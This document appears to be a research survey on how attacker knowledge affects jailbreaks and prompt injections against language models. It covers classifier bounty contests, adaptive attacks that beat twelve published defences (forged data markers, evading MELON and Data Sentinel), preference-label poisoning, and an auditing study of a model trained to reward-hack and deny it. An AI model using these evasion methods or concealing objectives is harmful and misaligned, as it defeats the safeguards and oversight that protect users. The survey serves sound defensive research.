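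According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people in a public contest in February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. The successful methods included encodings and role-play, which resemble the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues named.

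It is hard to tell why the second contest produced a universal jailbreak and the first did not. The questions were different, and an automated grader gave participants faster feedback. They could also read the newly released paper, which explains the method and includes a constitution for chemical weapons. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no grader and could test an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them.

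The contest produced one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats. It got the model to answer every question in the contest, and its discoverer could have shared it with people who had done none of the work. For this kind of attack, the number of failures before the first success mostly measures the effort needed to find it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier design again, along with three successors, under a similar protocol with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five.

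| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version first checks the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it avoids the prototype's main drawback. Its ranking as the most robust of the four is less certain, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would yield between three and four vulnerabilities on average, so finding one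 or none would not be very unusual.

The result for the third system in the table depended heavily on who attacked it. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions in two ways, both of the kind that had worked against the oldest design. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. However, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack that only queries the model (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their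 Capabilities* (2026), this attack also evades the classifiers on newer Claude models with little loss of capability.

Some published figures cover much less than these contests did. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Blocking that technique mattered because it had prompted US export controls, but the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

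### Skill as a substitute for knowledge

Two attackers with the same knowledge can differ greatly in skill. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this by using language models as the attackers. They removed the refusals of 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings. In three of the four attack methods, the attacker saw the target's reply and a score, then revised its prompt. Each method allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and one successful attempt was enough. For each pairing, they kept the result of the most successful method.

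As a measure of capability, they used the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For each target, they then fitted

logit(ASR) = kδ + b,

which gives an S-shaped curve. A larger k makes success more sensitive to the gap, and b determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable.

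Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.41, and its curve has k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. For an attacker that scores 0.21, the gap is about −0.96 and the predicted success rate is 14%. For an attacker that scores 0.60, the gap is about 0.77 and the predicted rate is 66%. Both attackers know the same things about the target's alignment training, so a "black-box" success rate means little without some indication of the attacker's skill.

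The scores given to the attackers mattered less. In a separate test of one method, a better scoring model did not raise the success rate over 25 attempts and only helped pick out the best prompt. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their results in social-science subjects such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion plays a part, but the correlation doesn't establish a cause, since more capable models do better on nearly every test.

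Capability explains only part of a target's robustness. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted success rate ranges from 18% for Llama-3.2-1B to 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. That range excludes four early Llama models that were far more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues suggest was due to unusually strict refusals or training against attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and three OpenAI reasoning models, the curve explained only 29% to 47% of the variation in success rates. These four models were more capable than every attacker, so the experiment could not test them against an equally capable one.

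Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that people will become less successful at jailbreaking as models overtake them. The direction follows from the fitted curves, but the predicted levels are doubtful. The forecast uses b = −0.79, which gives a 31% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median of the values they list for individual targets, excluding the four early Llama models, is 1.23, which gives 77%. They acknowledge that four attack methods don't cover everything people try, and that a person who finds a trick for one request can reuse it for another. A model trained specifically to attack could also do better than its test score suggests.

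These results qualify the argument by Wei and colleagues that scale would not help, because more capable targets did resist a given attacker better. But attackers also improve, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. A success rate measured with last year's attackers can therefore be too low now, even if the target and public knowledge about it haven't changed.

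### Building a surrogate from replies

A query-only attacker can also build a surrogate through behavioural distillation. The attacker sends the target model many questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes an open model to reproduce them. The resulting model, θ̂, approximates the target's behaviour, and the attacker needs no access to the target's weights or training data. Recovering the original training examples from a model is a different attack.

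In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to Meditron, the resulting surrogate and the original Llama model. A safety classifier judged 86% of the surrogate's answers unsafe, compared with 66% of Meditron's and 46% of the original Llama's. On 5,000 automatically generated prompts, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%, in the same order.

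The surrogate did not learn Meditron's refusals, but Jahan and Sun had deliberately trained it on ordinary medical questions and left refusals out. Their results show that copying a model's useful answers doesn't also copy its safety training, and can make the surrogate less safe than it was before. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker who also collected refusals could reproduce them.

The surrogate also copied Meditron's ordinary behaviour less closely than the paper's phrase "strong fidelity" suggests. On one measure of similarity in meaning to Meditron's answers, the surrogate scored 0.42, while the original Llama scored 0.50 without any training on those answers. On another measure, the surrogate was slightly closer, scoring 0.35 to the original Llama's 0.32.

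The unsafe percentages also need some caution. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 harmful prompts, yet the classifier labeled 66% (33) of its replies unsafe. The classifier must therefore have flagged many replies that did not really answer the question. It also flagged the surrogate's replies to the same 33 prompts and to ten more.

An attacker who wants to jailbreak the target needs attacks that transfer to it from the surrogate. Jahan and Sun tested the opposite direction by optimising 100 harmful prompts against Meditron and then trying them on the surrogate, where all 100 succeeded. This is unsurprising because the surrogate rarely refuses, and it is weak evidence of whether the surrogate would help in planning an attack on Meditron. A useful surrogate would need to refuse roughly what the target refuses, so the attacker would have to collect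 the refusals that this experiment left out.

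## Attackers who know how the defence works

Developers and researchers often publish how their defences work, so attackers can study them before an attack. In the notation above, an attacker who has read the paper or documentation knows R, the recipe, but has neither D, the safety data, nor θ_c, the checkpoints. For example, someone who has read about StruQ, which trains a model to keep its instructions apart from the data it is working on, knows that the training includes simulated prompt injections and roughly how to make similar ones, but has only D̂. Researchers who audited StruQ and a related method, SecAlign, had saved training checkpoints, which gave them much more information.

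Many defences also have parts outside the model, such as a filter or an extra prompt. The vector K has no entry for these parts, except for safety classifiers, which J covers. A threat model therefore has to state separately whether the attacker knows the design of the other parts.

### Reading about a defence and learning by trial

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, whereas a fixed attack stays the same whatever the defence. An attacker can adapt by reading about the defence or by repeatedly trying an attack and changing it based on the result. Papers often call both methods "adaptive", but an attacker may be able to use only one. Someone who knows nothing about a defence can still get past it by trial and error, while an attacker with full knowledge of it may have only one attempt.

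*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites users' prompts, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A defence-unaware attacker doesn't know a defence exists, a defence-aware attacker knows one is active but not which rewriting rule it uses, and a rule-aware attacker knows the rule. The experiments use only fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against the unaware attacker, and the paper makes no claim of robustness against the rule-aware one.

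Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how often an attacker succeeds by trial and error without knowing which defence is in place. The attacker was a small language model with up to ten attempts at each harmful request. The strongest defence added safety instructions to every prompt and had the defended model review its own reply. To find out what the attacker learned from the replies, they also ran the attack on Qwen2.5-7B with the replies hidden, so that the attacker was told only that it had failed. The table shows how many of 100 requests succeeded.

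| | One fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defence | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from having more attempts. Seeing the replies added only two and seven successes, which could be due to chance. A more capable attacker might learn more from a refusal than this one did.

Tests that use fixed attacks can also rank defences wrongly. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues compared a reminder of the model's safety obligations with a method that marks the user's text as data. Fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against the marking, but with ten attempts the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%.

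More attempts can have an even larger effect on AI agents that browse the web. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on 1,024 tasks with agents built on seven models. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise them in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

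Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They achieved rates above 90% against most of them, using four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's weights to optimise text added to a prompt, as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them against only one defence.
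- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. It proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. Its weights change as it learns what works.
- **Search** keeps a collection of promising attacks and asks a language model to improve on them. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the search can make up to 800 queries per case.
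- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The paper has three access settings (white-box, black-box with token scores, and black-box without them), but it doesn't use them to compare attackers on the same defence. The attackers also had different information about the defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methodology section of each defence's paper. The description of the search attacker mentions such information only for one test, against MELON. The table gives the most successful automated attack on each defence.

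| Defence | How it works | Attack | Told how the defence works? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Search | Not mentioned | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Not mentioned | 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | Methodology section | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Methodology section | 100 |
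| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Methodology section | 100 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | Not mentioned | 96 |
| Protect AI | Filters injections | Search | Not mentioned | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filters injections | Search | Not mentioned | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filters injections | Search | Not mentioned | 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters injections | Search | Not mentioned | 71 |
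| Data Sentinel | Tests the input with a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Methodology section | All cases |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a hidden instruction | Search | Paper and implementation | 95 |

The search was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that may contain injections. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the tests of Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which was tested with Llama-3.3-70B. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and attacks varied. Success also depended heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and 47% of the time against Spotlighting.

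Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are the defences most relevant to alignment training, because they change the model itself. All three train it on example attacks in the hope that it will also resist new ones. The attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded on every request tested from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attacker mostly succeeded against StruQ by making planted text look like instructions from the system's developer.

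Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B, so its results can be compared with those of the original model. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against it was 2%. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original and 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The search succeeded 100% of the time against the original and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, but the median number of queries to the first success rose from 14 to 37. The training therefore worked well against the fixed attack but only slowed down a persistent attacker.

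Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Training did help when developers generated new attacks against the classifier as it learned. *SecPO* (2026) reports a more effective trained-in defence, which cut the success of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B by an order of magnitude and made them more expensive. On one benchmark, 140 attacks still succeeded, and in 75 of those the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack.

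The human competition and the search attack had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every one. However, each combination had only one search run but many human participants, though usually fewer than 500. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

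The organisers did not tell participants that a defence might be in place, yet participants collectively got past all of the defences. Most submissions failed, and with MELON in place no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model, so success per attempt was again very different from success per case. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers details of the defences, because this is the strongest threat model, but their competition didn't test how much those details would help.

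### Two defences that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably interfered, so Data Sentinel flags it as unsafe.

The successful attack redefined the user's task, rather than openly replacing it, so that the model would answer the attacker's question while the separate model still repeated the key. In tests on sorting messages by sentiment and detecting spam, the attacker could redirect the model from either task to the other. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker's score partly reflected how likely the separate model was to repeat the key, which an outsider who saw only the final text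 would not know.

MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a hidden instruction to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm.

The MELON experiment is the only one in Nasr and colleagues' paper that directly compares attackers with different knowledge. Without explicit knowledge of the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, because it happened to find texts that caused the harmful action only in the normal run. The researchers then gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation. The search quickly arrived at the strategy of telling the agent to behave differently when it was summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

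Against the same model and defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. Replacing it with a search therefore added 53 percentage points, and giving the search information about MELON added another 19. That information seems more valuable when measured by the attacker's failure rate, which fell from 24% to 5%.

The AgentDojo subset has 80 cases, so the attacker succeeded in about 61 without knowledge of the defence and 76 with it. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 29 percentage points for the difference. The choice of cases alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the interval doesn't account for variation between searches, which Nasr and colleagues describe as high. They don't report repeated runs for this comparison.

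The result also covers only one defence on one model. MELON particularly favours an informed attacker because it relies on the attacker not knowing the hidden instruction. The attacker learned the design and this instruction together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the design from that of knowing the instruction, which is more like a secret key. MELON also works outside the model, so the 19 points are not an estimate of what an attacker gains from reading about alignment training.

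The other results are even weaker evidence of how much knowledge helps an attacker. The original evaluations mostly used fixed attacks or general-purpose optimisation with small budgets. The new attackers had more computing power and far more attempts, with feedback after each one, and some also had a description of the defence. Because all of this changed at once, the rise in success can't be attributed to knowledge alone. For Meta SecAlign, knowledge may have contributed nothing to the rise from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, so they didn't need to know which advantage contributed most.

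### Separating knowledge from attempts

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more cleanly. It studies language models that sort news articles by topic, with an alarm that goes off when the model's confidence in its answer is low. The attacker adds a note to an article to make the model choose a particular wrong topic.

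An attacker who doesn't know about the alarm only states the topic in the note. One who knows that the alarm depends on confidence adds a sentence saying that the topic is certain, but never queries the model. The table gives the results, in per cent, from the larger of two tests, which used 400 articles.

| Model | Attacker knows about the alarm? | Topic changed | Changed topics that raised no alarm | Changed with no alarm, of all eligible articles |
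|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | No | 65 | 36 | 23 |
| | Yes | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Kimi-K3 | No | 31 | 54 | 17 |
| | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | No | 30 | 53 | 16 |
| | Yes | 100 | 99 | 99 |

An attacker who knew what the alarm measured could almost always evade it. A third attacker, who could also query the model to search for better wording, changed the topic without triggering the alarm in 98% to 100% of cases. The added sentence already worked almost every time, so this result doesn't show that queries are useless in general.

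The sentence also made the models far more likely to choose the wrong topic, so an attacker who had never heard of the alarm could have added it for that reason alone. But it also helped to avoid the alarm, since a larger share of attacks went unnoticed even among the articles where both notes changed the topic. The task was sorting text, so the size of the effect may be very different for a model's trained refusals.

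Yao and colleagues also found that a small detail of the system can change how much the same knowledge helps an attacker. One defence put each article between two markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the markers can forge the closing one, so that the rest of their note seems to be outside the article. On gpt-6-luna, this raised the success rate from 29% to 89% when the rules came after the question, but the forged marker worked only 4% of the time when the same rules were in the system prompt.

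*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller advantage for attackers who know the defences when agents have several of them. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time against three combinations of defences. Attacks written with knowledge of the defences and their order succeeded in 8%, 8% and 11% of runs, with 100 runs for each combination.

Part of this increase may be due to better attacks. When Chen and colleagues switched the defences off, the attacks tailored to the combination with the 11% result succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the fixed attacks. They then gave an automated attacker the same knowledge and up to five attempts, and it succeeded on one of ten tasks against each of two combinations and one of eight against the third. One success in ten tasks is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so these tests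 can't show whether feedback helped.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested separately how knowing the defence and being able to retry affect an attacker's success against medical systems in which several language models discuss a case. The attacker adds text to the patient's record to change the decision, and the defence removes clinical judgements that the patient's symptoms and test results don't support. On the main benchmark, attackers who didn't know the defence and wrote their text once succeeded in about 4% to 7% of cases, depending on the system. Attackers who knew the defence but wrote their text once succeeded in 3% to 14%. Attackers who didn't know the defence but could rewrite their text after seeing the system's answer succeeded in 27% to 35%.

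Retries therefore seem to have helped more than knowledge. Without the defence, the rewritten attacks also succeeded more often (54% to 84% of cases) than the defence-aware ones (19% to 52%). Sakib and colleagues designed the defence to check whether a claim fits the evidence, which may be hard to get around even for an attacker who knows about it.

Other experiments give the attacker both knowledge of the defence and feedback. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that look harmless but lead an agent to a malicious page or download. The unaware attacker used a fixed pop-up, while the adaptive attacker received a description of the defence, though not its weights, and up to ten rounds of feedback. The adaptive attacker's average success rate was higher, rising from about 81% to 92% against agents that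 read the page's elements as well as a screenshot, and from about 78% to 92% against agents that saw only the screenshot.

The averages rose fairly little because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. Attack success rose most against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, from 15.9% to 80.6% with one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% with the other. It isn't possible to tell how much of this increase came from the description and how much from the feedback.

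For another detector, WARD-2B, a new kind of attack mattered much more than knowledge of the defence. With the screenshot-only agent, WARD-2B stopped every attack in a test on 52 pages from an older benchmark, whose pop-ups contained explicit instructions. The new fixed pop-ups succeeded 91.5% of the time, and adapting them raised the rate only to 96.1%. An attacker may not need to know how a defence works if its developers prepared it for a different kind of attack.

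Zhang and colleagues also took pages that had worked against one model and tried them on two others with the same defences. Average success ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, so an attacker who knows the defence may be able to practise on a different model without querying the target. The pages often worked just as well on the new models when they had no defence, so this result doesn't show that the attacks depended on knowing the defence.

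Attackers can know different things about a defence. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep its AI agents to their intended tasks. The paper tests the filter against language models acting as attackers, with three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, and the full list of requests that the filter allows. All the attackers could retry after failing.

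The list helped the attackers most, and knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage once they knew there was a filter. The filter blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker when it had the list, and at least 90% in the other tests. Pal and colleagues were testing their own company's product. The attacking models also refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so a willing attacker with the same information might do better.

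## Attackers and auditors who know the training data

An attacker may have the safety data, D in the notation above, without knowing how the defence works, or may know how it works without having the data. There is little direct evidence on how much the data helps in an attack. The closest evidence comes from two 2025 studies. In one, researchers varied a model's safety data and measured how well its refusals survived later training. In the other, teams with different access looked for a hidden flaw in a model. These teams were not trying to attack the model, so their results show what training data can reveal but are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

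### What the examples give away

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) print three records from their safety dataset, which they built on prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection. Each record pairs a one-sentence harmful question with a one-paragraph refusal. An attacker with all 7,774 prompts could count how many concern drugs or violence and how many disguise what they ask for. Two of the three printed refusals open with the same stock phrases, and an attacker who knows how a model usually opens its refusals knows which words an attack has to make unlikely.

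Preference data reveals more. *Addition by Subtraction* notes that in safety training, the chosen reply to a request can be a refusal and the rejected reply can contain the prohibited content. Anyone who obtains such a dataset therefore gets some harmful answers and examples of what the developer counts as a violation.

Gaps in the training data may interest an attacker most, such as scarce languages or missing formats like requests that unfold over several messages. But the model may still behave safely there, because models often generalise beyond their examples. Olmo 3's safety score, for instance, went up during a reinforcement-learning stage that had no safety prompts. Coverage doesn't guarantee protection either, since the attacks by Wei and colleagues worked even on the developers' own test prompts. An attacker still has to query the model, or a good surrogate, to find out which gaps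 in the data are weaknesses in the model.

### Safety data that resembles a later task

Fine-tuning a model, even on harmless examples, can weaken its refusals. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that the damage depends on how closely the new examples resemble the original safety data. In their account, refusals learned from a narrow range of text are easy to overwrite with more text from the same range. Developers rarely publish how they trained their chat models, so the researchers couldn't test this on existing ones and did the safety training themselves.

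They started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. They used 52,000 public examples to train it to hold a conversation, and mixed in safety data made up of BeaverTails prompts and replies from Meta's finished Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To select the safety data, they ran every safety example through a chat model with no safety training and recorded the model's internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers that roughly summarizes the text. They did the same for the examples in a later fine-tuning task, then scored each safety example by its average cosine similarity to the task examples. Cosine similarity is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then trained separate models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task, the 5,000 least similar, and 5,000 chosen at random, and repeated this with subsets of 1,000. Because there were only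 7,774 safety examples, the most and least similar 5,000 have 2,226 in common, which weakens the contrast between them.

Next, they fine-tuned each model on the task. One task was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and another was a set of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Finally, they gave each model harmful requests from a standard test and had a classifier judge the replies. The harmfulness score is the percentage it judged unsafe.

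The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. The added defence mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The scores before fine-tuning are averages over four tasks for the most and least similar subsets.

| Later fine-tuning | Added defence | All 7,774 safety examples | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
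| Alpaca | No | 32.33 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| Alpaca | Yes | 21.67 | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 |
| 100 harmful examples | No | 64.00 | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |
| 100 harmful examples | Yes | 44.33 | 46.67 | 45.00 | 40.67 |

In the Alpaca results with no added defence, the models trained on the most and least similar examples began almost equally safe, at 7.00% and 6.67%. The same harmless fine-tuning then raised the first to 44.67% and the second to 39.67%, a gap of 5 points. With the added defence, the scores were 27.67% and 17.33%, a gap of about 10 points. The paper's abstract gives 10.33 points as the largest reduction, although its tables contain a few larger gaps.

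A single gap of 5 points is weak evidence. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case the gap is 15 replies. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 13 points. That interval leaves out any variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. The 10-point gap is more convincing, with an interval of about 4 to 17 points.

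The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The paper's tables allow 48 comparisons between the most and the least similar safety data, across two Llama and two Gemma models, four tasks, two subset sizes and, for the smaller Llama model, two added defences. In 47 of them, the model trained on the most similar data ended up less safe. The comparisons aren't independent, since some start from the same trained model, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce that result.

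The exception is the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on openly harmful examples without an added defence. The version with the most similar safety data scored 67.00%, and the version with the least similar data scored 69.67%. Both had lost most of their safety training, which is perhaps unsurprising because the fine-tuning trained them to do what they had previously been trained to refuse.

The other three models complicate this explanation. Hsiung and colleagues say the subsets produce equally safe models before the later fine-tuning, and that holds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. But with 5,000 examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama started at 16.67% with the most similar data and 10.33% with the least similar. The smaller Gemma model started at 32.33% and 23.33%. Part of the gap after fine-tuning may therefore have existed beforehand, because these models gained less safety from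 the more similar examples.

The amount of safety data also mattered. Without an added defence, the model trained on all 7,774 safety examples before Alpaca fine-tuning scored 32.33%, compared with 39.67% for the model trained on only the 5,000 least similar to the task. The full set gave the lower score even though it included the examples most like the task. A developer who discarded examples for being too similar could easily lose more than they gained.

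### Does the result support keeping safety data private?

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep their safety data confidential. They argue that if fine-tuning does more damage when its data resembles the safety data, an attacker who has seen the safety data could write a fine-tuning set that imitates it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment doesn't test it, because no attacker in the study used the safety data to design an attack. They varied the safety data and held the later fine-tuning task fixed, whereas a real attacker would choose the task after the safety data was fixed.

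The reversed experiment could come out either way. An attacker could write examples far more similar to the safety data than Alpaca is, and the effect might then be larger than the gaps in the table. But similarity to refusals may matter only when it arises the way the researchers arranged it. A direct test would give two attackers the same finished model and the same budget of harmless-looking examples, show only one of them the safety data, and compare the results.

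The second attacker in that test would already do well. Before the main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues sorted the Alpaca examples into 20 groups by their internal representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat and picked 100 from a group of requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. This didn't require the model's safety data. Fine-tuning on these 100 harmless examples took the model with the full safety data from 3.33% to 69.67%, slightly above the 64.00% reached with 100 openly harmful ones. Having the safety data could add at most about 30 points, and probably much less in practice.

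The case for secrecy is stronger where a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model and screens what they upload. Openly harmful examples would presumably fail the screening, so an attacker would need harmless-looking ones that do a lot of damage. Safety data might help the attacker find them. But the requests for lists would probably pass the screening, and a customer could try something similar without seeing any safety data.

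Keeping the training data secret also protects less if outsiders can make a good substitute. Hsiung and colleagues obtained refusals like those of Llama-2-7B-Chat by sending that model public prompts and saving the replies. An attacker could build D̂ the same way from any model that answers queries. It is unknown how closely such a substitute would match the real data's usefulness in an attack. In the classifier experiments by Suciu and colleagues, the difference between substitute and real data varied a great deal with the attack.

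Their other recommendation follows more directly from what they measured. A company with several versions of a model, each trained on different safety data, could compare a customer's data with each version's safety data and fine-tune the version whose safety data is least similar. The company needs its own safety data for this but doesn't have to publish it.

### Reversed preference labels

Preference data offers a more direct way to use safety data against a model, because the same records can teach the opposite lesson. For one record, DPO minimises

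L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log (π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log (π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))].

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π_ref is the probability the model gave it before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training raises m, which makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful reply. Swapping the two labels turns m into −m, so training then favours the harmful reply.

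By 2024, researchers had used reversed preferences to undo the safety training of open-weight models. That work is now mostly of historical interest. Other researchers soon got a similar effect without preference data or further training, by combining the token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. An attacker who holds the weights has several easier methods, none of which needs the developer's data.

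Later research on reversed labels has mostly studied tampering during training, where the attacker knows about the training and can also influence it. For example, *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a dishonest training service that changes the preference records on topics of its choice, so that the customer's reward model learns the wrong preferences.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out which labels an attacker should swap in a simplified model where a reply's log-probability is linear in some features ψ(x, y), apart from a normalising term. Let Δ = ψ(x, y_c) − ψ(x, y_r). The gradient of the loss for one record is −βσ(−m)Δ with the correct labels and βσ(m)Δ with swapped ones. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the swap shifts the gradient by exactly βΔ, whatever the model's current weights are. An attacker who knows the records and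 the features can therefore calculate in advance which few swaps will produce the desired change in the gradient. The paper also gives two conditions under which no attack with a limited number of swaps can succeed.

Here the attacker needs to know the data, because Δ comes from the records. The defender may know much less. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the defender has a dataset that may have been altered and knows an upper limit on the number of swapped labels, but has no examples known to be clean.

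### The blind auditing game

The clearest comparison between people with and without access to the training data comes from an auditing experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They first trained Claude on fictional documents that described these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective as well as the individual habits.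 Finally, they trained it not to admit any of this when questioned.

Three teams received the model's weights, a one-line description of its training stages and a large sample of the training data. The sample had about 70,000 examples from supervised fine-tuning, about 10,000 from reinforcement learning, and 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About 450 of those sequences, or one in 10,000, came from the fictional documents. The fourth team could only query the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and list more than 90% of them.

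| Team | Access | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Training data; had the weights but only queried the model | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
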